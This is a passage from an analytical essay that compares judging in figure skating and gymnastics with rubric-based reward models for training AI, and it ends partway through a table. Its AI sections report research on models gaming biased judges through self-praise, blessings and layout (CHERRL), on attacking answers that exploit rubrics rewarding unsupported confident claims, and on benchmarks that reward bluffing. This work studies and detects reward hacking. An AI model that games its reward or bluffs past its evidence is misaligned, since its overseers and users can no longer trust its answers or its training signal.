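Failed jumps may also lower the component marks. According to the ISU, the judges gave Malinin 89.71 for components in the team event. Five days later, in the individual event, he got 81.72, about two points less for each of his four failed jumps. If a fall on a quad Lutz loses two extra points in this way, the jump's break-even chance rises from 17 to 36 per cent. This estimate is rough, because his skating between the jumps may also have been worse. Score sheets also don't account for the risk of injury, which can end a season.

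The formula also treats each jump separately, but bad jumps tend to come together. If Malinin landed each quad 90 per cent of the time and one failure didn't affect the next, he would fail four or more out of seven only about once in 370 performances. Nerves, or the shock of the first mistake, seem a more likely explanation than bad luck. Linked failures don't change the average score of a seven-quad programme, but they make a disastrous performance more likely.

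Skaters want to win, so a higher average score is only useful if it helps them do that. Malinin skated last. Hersh (2026), in *Many questions, few answers for Malinin in Milan*, notes that Malinin's nearest rival, Yuma Kagiyama, had already made mistakes on three of his first five jumping passes. Mikhail Shaidorov had the best free skate of the night, scoring 198.64. Malinin had scored 200.03 in the team event with a triple Axel in place of the quad, and since he led after the short program, the same score would have won him the gold medal.

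It doesn't follow that the quad Axel lost him the competition. Replacing his three popped jumps with plain triples of the same type would have added about 15 points, still leaving him 27 behind Shaidorov in the free skate. At the world championships in March he took the safer course, doing triples instead of the quad Axel and quad loop. Those triples earned 13 points less than the quads had in December, but he still won the free skate with 218.11, according to the ISU's score sheet.

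A competitor who is well behind has the opposite incentive, because a safe performance guarantees defeat. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) tested how rank affects risk-taking among weightlifters. They must announce the weight before each lift, so the risk an athlete chose can be separated from how well the lift went. Athletes just behind the leaders took the most risk, while those further ahead or further back took less. Athletes near the top also did worse than expected at the weights they chose. Weightlifting has no marks for quality, so this is only indirect evidence about skating, but the worse performance near the top would fit what happened to Malinin.

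### Falls and dangerous skills in gymnastics

Gymnastics judges deduct a fixed 1.0 for a fall. Suppose a gymnast would score T with an easier skill, and a harder one adds d, which officials still credit if she falls. The harder skill then earns T + d if she stays up and T + d − 1 if she falls. Assuming she never falls on the easier skill and does both equally well, the upgrade breaks even when her probability of staying up is p* = 1 − d. If the upgrade adds 0.2, she needs to stay up at least 80 per cent of the time. The break-even rate for a skater's quad Lutz is far lower.

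A gymnast could still win after a fall, however. At the 2006 world championships in Aarhus, the first under the open-ended code, Vanessa Ferrari of Italy fell from the balance beam but won the all-around by 0.275 points over the American Jana Bieger. The deduction for a fall was 0.8 that year. In 2005, under the old code, Chellsie Memmel had beaten Nastia Liukin by 0.001, and one fall by either would have decided the title. Ferrari's win, which critics of the new code cited, shows that total scores had spread out enough for a champion to survive a fall. It doesn't prove that the code rewarded a gamble, because she would have won by more if she had stayed on the beam.

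The Produnova vault is a better example of a risk that the points encouraged. After a handspring off the table, the gymnast does two forward somersaults and cannot see the floor until shortly before she lands. If she rotates too little, she can land on her neck. The vault is named after Yelena Produnova of Russia, who performed it in competition in 1999. Its difficulty value was 7.1 at the 2012 Olympics, 7.0 from 2013 and 6.4 from 2017.

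The double-twisting Yurchenko, a common vault among leading gymnasts, was worth 5.8 points until 2016 and 5.4 from 2017. The riskier Produnova went from 7.0 to 6.4. Suppose a gymnast would get 9.0 for execution on the Yurchenko, 8.3 on a Produnova she lands and 7.3 on one where she falls. Under the earlier values, she would score 14.8 for the Yurchenko and either 15.3 or 14.3 for the Produnova, so she would need a 50 per cent chance of landing the Produnova to match the Yurchenko's score on average. Under the 2017 values, she would need a 70 per cent chance. The Produnova's value fell by 0.6 points, but only by 0.2 relative to the Yurchenko.

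For a gymnast who could do only a single twist, whose difficulty value fell from 5.0 to 4.6, the cut did not remove the incentive to try a Produnova. With the same execution marks, the single twist scored 14.0 before the cut and 13.6 after it, while a fallen Produnova scored 14.3 and then 13.7. She scored higher with the Produnova even if she always fell, provided her feet touched down first, because otherwise the vault scored zero. This may help explain why several of the gymnasts who tried the Produnova in the 2010s came from countries with few elite gymnasts, such as Yamilet Peña of the Dominican Republic and Fadwa Mahmoud of Egypt. Dipa Karmakar of India landed one low in the 2016 Olympic final and finished fourth, 0.15 points from a medal.

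The international federation has also used low values to discourage dangerous skills before they spread. In 2019 it gave 0.8 to Simone Biles's new beam dismount, a double somersault with two twists, saying it had considered gymnasts' safety, including the danger of landing on the neck. Biles publicly objected that the value was too low. In 2021 she made the same complaint about the provisional 6.6 for her Yurchenko vault with a piked double somersault, and suggested that officials did not want her too far ahead of everyone else.

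Both sides have a point. Under the simple rule above, holding back a tenth of a point raises the chance of success needed to break even by ten percentage points, which should deter a gymnast who lands the skill half the time. Biles would be above either threshold, so for her the lower value only means less credit for a harder skill. A single value cannot both discourage unprepared gymnasts and give Biles fair credit. When she competed the vault at the 2023 world championships, she accepted a 0.5-point deduction so that her coach could stand on the mat in case she fell.

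### When only the best attempt counts

In an Olympic snowboard halfpipe final, each rider has three runs and only the best one counts. Once a rider has a good score, a failed run can't lower it, so F equals T and the break-even chance is zero. As far as points go, any trick that would improve the score is worth trying, however unlikely the rider is to land it.

Counting only the best of three runs helps even a rider who takes the same risk every time. If she lands a trick 30 per cent of the time, she has a 66 per cent chance of landing it at least once in three tries (1 − 0.7³). At the 2022 Olympics, Ayumu Hirano of Japan fell on his first run and won with his third. A figure skater who fell on her first quad would still have that loss in her final score for the programme.

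Some methods of training AI models also count only the best of several attempts. A developer can have a model write several answers, then train it on the one with the highest reward. Walder and Karkhanis (2025) go further in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* and train a model to maximize the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They argue that rewarding each attempt separately makes a model settle on methods that already work, so it stops exploring and never solves the harder problems.

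Rewarding the best of several answers has a drawback when a user gets only one. Suppose a cautious way of answering always earns a reward of 0.7, and a bold way earns 1.0 with a 30 per cent chance and 0.2 otherwise. The bold way averages 0.44, but the best of four bold answers averages 0.81, so rewarding the best of four favours boldness. This is fine for a mathematical proof, because a program can check the attempts and discard the failures, but a patient who asks about a dose has no such check. Walder and Karkhanis suggest starting with a large k, the number of answers from which the best is chosen, and reducing it during training. This allows exploration early on and rewards reliability later.

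### Guessing and abstaining

A language model that doesn't know an answer can guess or say that it doesn't know. If a correct answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and an abstention score 0, then T and F are equal and p* is zero. A guess can only help. If a wrong answer instead costs c points, the formula becomes

$$p^*=\frac{0-(-c)}{1-(-c)}=\frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, a 1-point penalty for a wrong answer makes guessing worthwhile only above 50 per cent confidence. A 3-point penalty raises the threshold to 75 per cent, and a 9-point penalty raises it to 90 per cent.

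In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, found that most of the influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, so a developer who wants a high score has a reason to build a model that bluffs. They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself, so that it is clear when the model should answer and when it should admit uncertainty. They also attribute errors to facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, that appear only once in the training text and follow no pattern a model could learn.

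OpenAI's accompanying article compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost everything and got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52 per cent of the questions and got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong. o4-mini scores higher if only correct answers count. A penalty of 0.05 points per wrong answer would reverse the order, even though it would discourage only guesses with less than a 5 per cent chance of being right.

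Researchers have since used such penalties in training. TruthRL, a method that Wei, Yang and colleagues published in 2025, gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They report that it reduced hallucinations by 28.9 per cent across four benchmarks compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. The method depends on the model sometimes abstaining during training, because the algorithm can only reinforce responses that the model produces. It also needs a reliable way to tell correct answers from wrong ones, and many of the tasks for which developers use rubrics have none.

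### Rubrics that pay for unsupported answers

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rubrics written by language models reward bluffing. It used 169 tasks in which a question demands a firm conclusion that the supplied documents can't support. The question may rest on a false premise, credible sources may contradict each other, or the user may want a complete list of something that has no limit. The honest response is to explain the problem.

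One question required a single, unhedged percentage for the chance that the drug ivermectin prevents certain Covid-19 outcomes. The documents contained no trials on preventing infection, so they gave no basis for any number. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that awarded 15 points for giving a percentage, 15 for avoiding uncertain language and 20 for answering 0.0 per cent on prevention, on the reasoning that no trials meant no chance. An answer of 0.0 per cent scored 100 out of 100, while an honest explanation scored 36. Because the confident answer earned full marks without any evidence, it would have scored higher than the honest one at any level of doubt.

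For each task, a model wrote a rubric after seeing only the question and documents. A second model, Claude Opus 5, read the rubric and wrote an attacking answer, meant to score as high as possible. A third, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored this answer and a prepared honest one against the rubric. Opus 5 then compared the attacking answer with a certificate that listed what the evidence did and did not allow. Qin and colleagues counted a rubric as exploited if the attacking answer violated the certificate and scored at least as high as the honest one.

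On the 150 tasks given to all eleven rubric-writing models, the exploitation rate ranged from 8 per cent for Opus 5 to 26 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 tasks selected as hard because at least two of three reference models had failed them, it ranged from 36 to 98 per cent. A crude fixed rubric that rewarded decisive answers was exploited on 64 per cent of the hard tasks, and rubrics from seven of the eleven models were exploited more often. Rubrics written to follow the certificates were never exploited, so a rubric can reward honesty on these tasks if its writer knows what the evidence allows.

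An extra instruction to reward faithful handling of the evidence helped only partly. The rate on the hard tasks fell from 36 to 22 per cent for Opus 5, from 42 to 36 per cent for one version of GPT-5.6 and from 67 to 49 per cent for Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Sonnet 5 was larger than chance would easily explain. The researchers did not check whether the revised rubrics rewarded refusals too readily. A rubric that rewarded every refusal would resist this attack but be useless, so the benchmark also includes 48 questions that do have an answer, 36 of them written to look like traps.

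One early task asked about vitamin D and mortality, and its certificate penalised only an unsupported yes. The checking model therefore passed a confident no, although the evidence was too weak to support either answer. Qin and colleagues rewrote the certificate to penalise overclaiming in both directions.

The exact rates deserve little weight. With the same 45 rubrics, attacking answers and scores, the exploitation rate was 33 per cent when Opus 5 checked the certificates, 76 per cent when GPT-5.6 did and 67 per cent when Gemini 3.8 Flash did. GPT-5.6 and Gemini both flagged all 15 answers that Opus 5 flagged, so the models disagreed only about the rest. The attacking model could also read the rubric, which a policy in training normally can't. A policy would have to discover by trial that confident answers earn more, and the researchers didn't train one to see how quickly that happens.

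## Do judges mark each criterion independently?

A rubric with ten criteria gives ten pieces of information only if the judge decides each one separately. If a judge gives a skater higher marks for composition because he admires her jumps, part of the composition mark is a second mark for jumping. Jumps are then worth more than the table of values lists, and skaters gain less from working on their choreography than the rules intend.

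### Skating's two halves rise together

Component scores in skating follow element scores very closely. *Figure skating scores reveal a cold hard truth*, a 2020 conference abstract by Cheng and Gonzalez, reported a high correlation between the two across more than 18,000 performances in 120 competitions from the 2018-19 season. Their full article, *Technical and Program Component scores frozen together* (2022), covers 208 competitions from the same season and uses a straight line to predict the component score from the element score. The line accounts for at least 88.9 per cent of the variation in component scores (a correlation of at least 0.94) in each of the four disciplines (men's, women's, pairs and ice dance). In ice dance it accounts for 94.4 per cent (0.97).

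Cheng and Gonzalez infer that judges give higher component marks to skaters who do harder elements, which they call a difficulty bias. They advise skaters to spend most of their training on technical elements, and suggest that the ISU have separate officials mark elements and components. They also argue that jumps count for more than they appear to. In the free skate that won Nathan Chen the 2019 world title, jumps directly supplied 44.5 per cent of the total, not counting any influence they had on his component marks.

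The correlation is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. The data run from beginners to elite skaters, and skaters at different levels have different programme lengths, permitted elements and sets of components. A beginner's two totals are both low partly because of these rules, so the correlation would be high even if judges marked each criterion independently. The element score also includes grades of execution, so it reflects quality as well as difficulty. Ice dance has the highest correlation of the four disciplines even though it has no jumps, so judges being impressed by big jumps can't be the whole explanation.

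Cheng and Gonzalez suggest that future work should instead ask whether skaters with the same element score also get the same component score. In the Milan free skate, Alysa Liu and Adeliia Petrosian had element scores less than a point apart, but Liu's component score was 6.75 points higher. Petrosian's fall may account for some of that difference. In Moscow in 2019, Alexandra Trusova also got lower component marks than Evgenia Medvedeva, despite her quadruple jumps. Two pairs of skaters are little evidence of how judges mark on average, but they show that elite judges can mark elements and components separately when the contrast is large.

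### Telling skill from bias

The main difficulty is that better athletes tend to be better at everything. Suppose the quality mark $Q$ depends on an athlete's skill $S$ and, if judges are biased, also on the difficulty $D$ of what she attempts:

$$Q = aS + bD + \text{noise}$$

Judges are unbiased if $b$ is zero. But nobody can observe $S$ directly, and a researcher who simply compares $Q$ with $D$ will find a slope of

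$$b + a\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S,D)}{\mathrm{Var}(D)}$$

Skilled athletes choose harder content, so the second term is positive, which makes the slope positive even when $b$ is zero. Harder content also causes more real mistakes, which lowers the slope. Finding no relationship therefore doesn't prove that judges are fair, because a bias could be offsetting the effect of the extra mistakes.

Researchers need a way to hold skill constant. They can compare the same athlete's performances, compare different judges' marks for the same performance, or show one video to judges who have different information about the athlete. They can also use random assignment, such as a draw for the running order.

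### Difficulty bias in gymnastics

Gymnastics is a better test than skating because separate panels score difficulty and execution. *The Harder the Task, the Higher the Score* (Morgan and Rotthoff, 2014) found that gymnasts who attempted harder routines still received higher execution scores. It used data from the 2009 world championships in London, which had no team competition. This avoids mixing the effect of running order with that of ability, since coaches in team events usually send out their weakest gymnasts first.

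Morgan and Rotthoff acknowledge "some identification challenges". To allow for reputation, they controlled for whether a gymnast came from a "superstar" country, one with a strong medal record on that apparatus. This is a crude measure of skill, because it does not separate good gymnasts from weak ones among those from other countries. Those gymnasts received about 94 per cent of the marks in *Cultural Bias* (Callahan, Mulholland and Rotthoff, 2016), a later study of the same championships.

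*Revisiting difficulty bias, and other forms of bias, in elite level gymnastics* (Rotthoff, 2020) repeated the test with 1,239 performances from the 2013 world championships in Antwerp. This time the test used athlete fixed effects, which compare each gymnast's performances only with the same gymnast's on other apparatus. That prevents gymnasts who are better than their rivals at everything from creating a false link between difficulty and execution. Rotthoff found a difficulty bias among the 134 women but not the 258 men.

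For women, the estimated relationship was a curve, with both scores measured in standard deviations from the average for the apparatus:

$$\text{change in execution} = 0.195\,D - 0.147\,D^2$$

Increasing a routine's difficulty from one standard deviation below average to average raises the execution score by 0.34 standard deviations. Increasing it from average to one standard deviation above raises the score by only 0.05, and beyond about 0.66 standard deviations above average, more difficulty lowers the score. So most of the apparent bonus went to women who avoided an easy routine, rather than to those who did the hardest ones. When Rotthoff allowed the effect to differ by reputation, the bonus was much larger for women from the superstar countries.

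Fixed effects control for a gymnast's overall ability but not for her ability on a particular apparatus. A bars specialist will usually do both her hardest and her cleanest work on bars, so her difficulty and execution scores can rise together there even if judges mark them independently. A failed routine can also lower both scores, because officials don't credit skills the gymnast leaves out.

One failed vault may have had a large effect on Rotthoff's result. The lowest execution score in his data is 9.14 standard deviations below average. On women's vault, where the mean was 8.59 and the standard deviation 0.94, that is a score of zero. The lowest difficulty score, 6.36 standard deviations below average, probably belongs to the same vault. Squared, that is about 40, compared with about 1 for a typical routine, so this vault alone could substantially change the women's curve. Refitting the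 curve without it would be an easy check.

Callahan and colleagues control for gymnasts' skill by comparing judges who marked the same routine. For the 2009 championships, they knew the country of each of the six execution judges and the mark each one gave. They tested whether judges marked gymnasts from other countries higher or lower than the rest of the panel did. Harder routines raised execution marks more when the judge's country had a trade agreement with the gymnast's. The researchers treat such agreements as a sign of shared culture.

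Every judge on the panel saw the same routine, so the gymnast's skill can't explain why they responded differently to its difficulty. Callahan and colleagues suggest that hard routines contain unfamiliar moves with no settled standard, which leaves judges more discretion. Their method measures each judge against the others, so it can't detect a bias that all six share, such as scoring every hard routine 0.2 too high.

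### What a difficulty bias is worth to a gymnast

Suppose a gymnast can add a skill to her beam routine that raises her difficulty score by 0.2, but she falls on it a quarter of the time. A fall deducts 1.0, so the skill changes her score by 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05 on average, and she should leave it out. Now suppose execution judges give harder routines an extra 0.1, whether or not she falls. The skill then adds 0.3 before any deduction for a fall, so it raises her score by 0.05 on average. The success rate she needs to break even drops from 80 to 70 per cent.

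Rotthoff gives a similar example from Antwerp, where Larisa Iordache of Romania finished fourth in the all-around. He estimates that a bars routine one standard deviation harder would have added 0.89 to her difficulty score, which on its own would have left her fourth, but that the execution bonus would have moved her up to third. This assumes she could have done the harder routine just as well.

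A difficulty bias also weakens the federation's attempts to discourage dangerous skills. If officials list a vault 0.2 lower to deter gymnasts from attempting it and execution judges give 0.1 back, the deterrent is half as strong as officials planned.

### Reputation and earlier scores

Judges may also carry an opinion of the athlete from one mark to the next. In *The name game*, a master's thesis from the University of Ottawa, judges marked videos of 14 women's short programs under the 6.0 system. Judges who knew a skater placed her higher on average than judges who didn't, and gave her higher marks for both technical merit and artistic impression.

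The two groups did not differ significantly in the deductions they took or in how accurately they identified the elements. Knowing the skater seems to have affected how highly judges rated the performance, rather than what they saw in it. The sample was small, at fourteen skaters, but the result suggests that splitting a general impression into narrower questions could help if the questions are about things a judge can observe.

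An earlier score can influence judges the way a reputation does. In *Are judges influenced by past outcomes?*, Courty studied skating competitions, where results in the first stage affect when a skater performs in the second. Skaters just above and just below a cut-off have almost the same first-stage score but get different places in the running order, which gives judges different signals about them. Courty found that judges relied on first-stage results despite explicit instructions not to, particularly when the signal was coarse. A skater who had a bad short program can therefore lose points for it again in the free skate.

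### Running order

Rotthoff found no overall effect of running order in Antwerp once he accounted for difficulty. *Order Effects in Elite Gymnastics* (Joustra, Koning and Krumer, 2021) used better data for this question, covering 862 men's and 572 women's routines from apparatus finals at European championships, world championships and Olympics between 2009 and 2017. Officials draw lots for the order in these finals, so later gymnasts should be no better than earlier ones on average. The paper confirmed that the order was unrelated to gymnasts' qualification rank.

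Women who performed later got higher execution scores, by 0.01 to 0.03 points per place depending on the apparatus and the code in force. Between first and eighth place in the order, that adds up to 0.07 to 0.21 points. Men's scores showed no such effect, and order made no difference to difficulty scores for either sex. At the London Olympics, Catalina Ponor of Romania, who went second, and Aly Raisman of the United States, who went last, tied for third on beam. Raisman won the bronze because she had the higher execution score, but a shift of a few hundredths of a point in Ponor's favor would have given it to Ponor.

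Because the starting order was drawn at random, we can conclude that going later raised women's scores, but not that the judges were biased. Women who go later may perform better because they know what score they need. Joustra and colleagues also suggest that judges have more discretion in the women's events, where they can deduct up to one point for poor artistry on beam and two on floor. If this discretion explains the higher scores, the effect should be strongest on beam and floor and weak on vault and bars. Their estimate combines all four apparatus, so it doesn't show whether discretion is the reason.

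Both Rotthoff and Joustra and colleagues tested whether a gymnast's score depended on the performance immediately before hers, and neither found that it did.

### A model judge with a known bias

Developers of AI models can run an experiment that sports officials can't, which is to give a judge a known bias and watch a competitor train against it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a system for this called CHERRL. It calculates the training reward as

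$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b$$

Here $J_{\text{unbiased}}$ is the score from a model that marks the answer against a rubric. A second model checks for one irrelevant feature and sets $b$ to 1 if the answer has it and 0 if not. The constant $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus, 0.5 in the main experiments. An answer that scores 0.4 on the rubric would get 0.9 with the feature, more than a better answer that scores 0.8 without it. "Unbiased" means only that no bonus was added, so the first model may still have biases.

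Wang and colleagues tried four features: particular words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself, and a specific layout. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with each feature on two task sets, HealthBench and the instruction-following set VerInstruct. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bias, and the total reward kept rising while the rubric score levelled off or fell. The model didn't learn to use blessings on VerInstruct or the layout on HealthBench, perhaps because answers with those features were too rare for training to reinforce.

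The policy discovered some biases much sooner than others. Wang and colleagues compared each bias's discovery time to an odds ratio calculated from the first 60 training steps, before exploitation began. The ratio is the odds that a good answer has the feature, divided by the odds that a poor answer has it. A value above 1 means the feature appears more often in good answers.

| Tasks and rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step when exploitation began |
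|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct, layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Features that often appeared in good answers were reinforced along with those answers, so the policy used them more and found the bonus early. Self-praise appeared more often in poor answers, and the policy took several hundred steps to learn that it raised the reward. There were only six runs, but the order is the same within each set of tasks. The comparison with sport is mine, but difficulty and skill are mixed up in a similar way in gymnastics. This makes it hard for researchers to detect a bias there, whereas in CHERRL it made a bias easy for the policy to find.

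Once exploitation began, it usually spread quickly. In five of the six runs, use of the feature rose by at least 40 per cent within 100 steps. The layout spread more slowly, probably because the model found it harder to produce. When asked directly for each feature, the model produced the layout 66 per cent of the time and the others at least 95 per cent. Changing the size of the bonus barely affected how fast the layout spread.

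Exploitation did more harm in some runs than others. Training without a bonus raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. The score rose only to 43.2 with a bonus for blessings and to 44.4 with a bonus for particular words, so the model lost much of the benefit of training but ended no worse than it started. With a bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1.

Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent to find the step where exploitation began. It could read the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the split between the rubric score and the bonus. The agent compared early answers with late ones, guessed what had changed, and narrowed down when the change happened. The best version found exploitation in all six runs, and its estimates were off from the reference step by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that looked at each step separately missed exploitation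 in three runs. The policy exploited the bias in every run, so the results don't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

### Does one verdict influence another?

CHERRL adds its bonus to the total score, so it doesn't test whether a verifier's mark on one criterion affects its mark on the next. Developers could test this by changing one part of an answer and having the verifier mark it again. For example, in the reply about a child's fever from the first section, a developer could replace the correct dose with a wrong one, leave every other word alone, and check whether the verifier still credits the answer for plain language and for listing the warning signs.

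Suppose the verifier passes 90 of 100 such answers on plain language before the change and 80 afterwards. The wording is just as plain, so the drop of 10 percentage points measures how much the wrong dose affected the plain-language marks. The developer would also need to run the verifier twice on the unchanged answers, because it may mark the same answer differently each time. The edits would also have to avoid changing what the other criterion measures. A wrong dose makes an answer less safe, so a lower safety mark would be correct.

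Asking about one criterion at a time would stop the verifier from seeing its earlier verdicts, but it would take a separate call for every criterion. The verifier would also still read the whole answer each time, so a confident tone or an impressive list of facts could influence every verdict. Gymnastics has the same limitation. Execution judges sit on a separate panel from difficulty judges but watch the same routine, and Rotthoff notes that they often know from the warm-up what is coming.

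Marking each criterion separately may not produce a better model either. In the experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, the best results came from a judge that read all the criteria together and gave a single grade. That judge could let one criterion influence another, but it could also count a wrong dose more heavily than its listed weight. A fair comparison of the two methods would use the same rubrics and verifier, measure how much the verdicts influence one another, and have a reference panel mark the answers of the models trained with each method.

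## Does a panel cancel out its judges' biases?

Averaging a panel's marks reduces the effect of one judge's bias, but not of a bias that all the judges share. If one of nine judges marks a skater 1.8 points too high and the others are accurate, the average is 0.2 points too high. If all nine mark her 0.2 points too high, perhaps because they give extra credit for hard jumps, the average is also 0.2 points too high, and adding more judges with the same bias wouldn't lower it. Biases cancel only when some judges mark too high and others too low by about the same amount.

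National bias is the easiest bias to measure in individual skating judges, because a panel has at most one judge from each country and the ISU publishes every mark.

### How much judges favour their compatriots

Liu and Shen measured the compatriot premium in their ten seasons of marks from 620 judges at 172 competitions. For each judge, they worked out the total a performance would have received if the whole panel had given that judge's marks. They then compared these totals across judges of the same performance, so that skaters' ability couldn't affect the result, and allowed for how generous each judge usually was.

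Judges scored skaters from their own country higher than their colleagues did, by an average of 1.73 per cent of the scale. The scale is the season's best score in the same event and segment by anyone other than the top scorer. In the men's free skate of 2025-26, it was about 213 points. The average difference in that event, 1.41 per cent, would add 3.0 points to the judge's own total and about a third of a point to the official score, which combines nine judges' scores.

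Judges differ a lot in the premium they give compatriots. Among judges with enough marks to measure, the median premium was 1.65 per cent, but a tenth had premiums of 0.13 per cent or less and a tenth had premiums of 3.30 per cent or more. Some of this spread is chance, but 60 judges had a premium too large for chance to explain easily, and no judge was clearly biased against compatriots.

The premium was largest on the most subjective marks. In ice dance, which has no jumps, it was about twice as large as in men's and women's singles. Within singles, it was larger for step and choreographic sequences than for jumps and spins. Among the program components, it was smallest for skating skills and nearly always largest for composition.

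Judges also marked down their compatriots' rivals, by 0.12 per cent of the scale on average. Liu and Shen counted a skater as a close rival if she performed within three places of the judge's compatriot in the skating order. This definition works best in the second segment, where the leaders skate last, and the penalty in that segment was 0.20 per cent. Each penalty is small, but a skater has at most one compatriot on the panel and may face several judges from her rivals' countries. Three or four of these judges together take away 36 to 48 per cent of what one compatriot judge adds.

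### Is the bias deliberate?

A judge might favour a compatriot innocently, because they share a taste in choreography or because she knows the skater's abilities better. Liu and Shen conclude that at least a fifth of the average premium needs another explanation. Their evidence includes competitions that draw the start order of the first segment at random, where the premium was 1.99 per cent for a compatriot who skated first and 1.29 per cent for one who skated last. Neither taste nor familiarity should depend on a random draw, but a judge who wants to help has to guess how many extra points an early skater will need, while by the end she can see whether extra points would change anything.

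Their conclusion assumes that familiarity matters equally throughout an event. A judge who has seen few skaters that day may rely more on what she already knows about her compatriot, so a premium that comes from familiarity rather than favouritism could also shrink as she sees more skaters. The penalty on rivals is harder to explain without bias. In the second segment, judges marked a rival down by 0.26 per cent if the rival skated after their compatriot and the compatriot was still in contention. The penalty disappeared if the compatriot was out of contention.

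There is less evidence that judges trade votes by favouring one another's compatriots. Liu and Shen at first found that skaters with a compatriot among the other judges received a premium of 0.27 per cent on the total score. The premium halved and was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for signs of a skater's quality, such as earlier championship results. A premium of 0.25 per cent remained on component marks, which could reflect either vote trading or courtesy between colleagues.

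### Why dropping the highest and lowest marks barely helps

The ISU's trimmed mean protects a skater from one wild mark, but a modest bias rarely makes a judge's mark the highest on the panel. Suppose nine honest judges would give a programme these marks for composition:

8.00, 8.25, 8.25, 8.50, 8.50, 8.50, 8.75, 8.75, 9.00

Without the 8.00 and the 9.00, the other seven marks average 8.50. Suppose one judge adds 0.25 for a compatriot. If her honest mark was one of the middle seven, the trimmed mean rises by 0.25/7, or 0.036. That is more than the 0.028 she would add to an ordinary average, because the total is divided by seven instead of nine. If her honest mark was the 8.00 or the 9.00, trimming removes the effect completely. If she was equally likely to have given any of the nine marks, her bias adds 0.028 on average, the same as without trimming.

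A bias of a full point would be easier to catch, but on average 61 per cent of its effect would remain after trimming. If a judge whose honest mark is 8.25 gives 9.25 instead, trimming drops her mark. Another judge's honest 9.00, which would otherwise have been dropped, now counts, and this raises the trimmed mean by 0.107.

Liu and Shen calculated the effect for a panel whose honest marks vary at random around the skater's true quality, following a normal distribution. Setting the true quality at zero, a premium of $a$ from one judge raises the expected trimmed mean by

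$$\frac{a-E[\text{highest mark}]-E[\text{lowest mark}]}{7}$$

The nine marks add up to $a$ on average. Trimming removes the highest and lowest marks and divides the sum of the rest by seven. An ordinary average would rise by $a/9$, so the trimmed average's rise divided by $a/9$ gives the share of the bias that survives trimming. That share is about 97 per cent for a judge with the median bias and 87.5 per cent for a judge at the 95th percentile.

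Trimming also has no effect on the technical panel, whose decisions set the base values for everyone. Skaters scored 0.37 per cent of the scale higher when the technical controller, the official who supervises that panel, was a compatriot. All of that difference goes into the official score. In the same analysis, a compatriot judge's marks were 1.86 per cent higher, but on a panel of nine this adds only about 0.2 per cent to the official score. The figure for the controller is less certain because it comes from comparing different performances.

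### The 2026 Olympic ice dance title

In Milan, Laurence Fournier Beaudry and Guillaume Cizeron of France beat Madison Chock and Evan Bates of the United States by 1.43 points. The French couple won the rhythm dance, the first segment, by 0.46 and the free dance by 0.97. In the free dance, the French judge's marks put them 7.71 points ahead, while five of the other eight judges scored the Americans higher. The ISU had drawn the panels at random from a pool of thirteen judges. The French judge judged both segments, and the American judge only the free dance.

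Liu and Shen rescored the event for all 90,090 pairs of panels that the draw could have produced. Judges who had judged in Milan kept their marks, with a small adjustment for the new panel. For the others, Liu and Shen estimated a neutral mark and added the typical biases of judges from the same country. The winner changed in 57 per cent of the redraws, or about 45 per cent when they also added random disagreement between judges.

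Unbiased judges would sometimes produce a different winner too. When Liu and Shen took the Milan scores as the couples' true quality and added only random disagreement, a different couple won in 32 to 34 per cent of redraws. This range should be compared with the 45 per cent figure, because the 57 per cent figure comes from a version with no random disagreement. On these estimates, national bias raised the chance of a different champion from about a third to a little under half.

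The effect of the draw is clearest in the rhythm dance:

| Which of the two judges sat | French couple led, no random disagreement | French couple led, with random disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Only the French judge (as in Milan) | 80% | 65% |
| Both | 11% | 42% |
| Neither | 0% | 24% |
| Only the American judge | 0% | 12% |

Seating the French judge raised the French couple's margin by an average of about 0.8 points in the rhythm dance and 0.6 in the free dance, which together almost exactly equal their winning margin.

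This doesn't prove that the wrong couple won. The French judge may honestly have preferred the French couple, and a redraw that leaves her out removes her honest opinion along with any bias. In redraws that excluded both judges and included random disagreement, the French couple led the rhythm dance 26 per cent of the time but the free dance 62 per cent of the time.

The choice of judges matters most when the competition is close. The women's champion changed in 20 to 27 per cent of panel redraws, whereas honest disagreement alone would have changed it in 14 to 19 per cent. The men's and pairs champions had won by more than ten points and kept their titles in every redraw. Liu and Shen suggest seating either all the judges from the leading skaters' countries or none of them. The ISU already bars members of the Olympic technical panel from events where it expects a compatriot to finish in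 the top five.

### Hiding judges' names, then publishing them

After the 2002 scandal, the ISU stopped revealing which judge had given which mark. A judge who had agreed to trade votes could no longer prove that she had kept the deal, but journalists and researchers could no longer see who favoured whom. Eric Zitzewitz's *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (2014) found that the advantage of having a compatriot on the panel grew slightly after the reform. The ISU had replaced the whole scoring system at about the same time, so this result can't isolate the effect of anonymity, but it gives no sign that secrecy reduced the bias.

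The ISU went back to publishing named marks in the 2016-17 season, and the compatriot premium later fell in two steps:

| Seasons | Average premium | What the ISU did around the start of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2016-17 to 2017-18 | 2.43% | Named the judges again |
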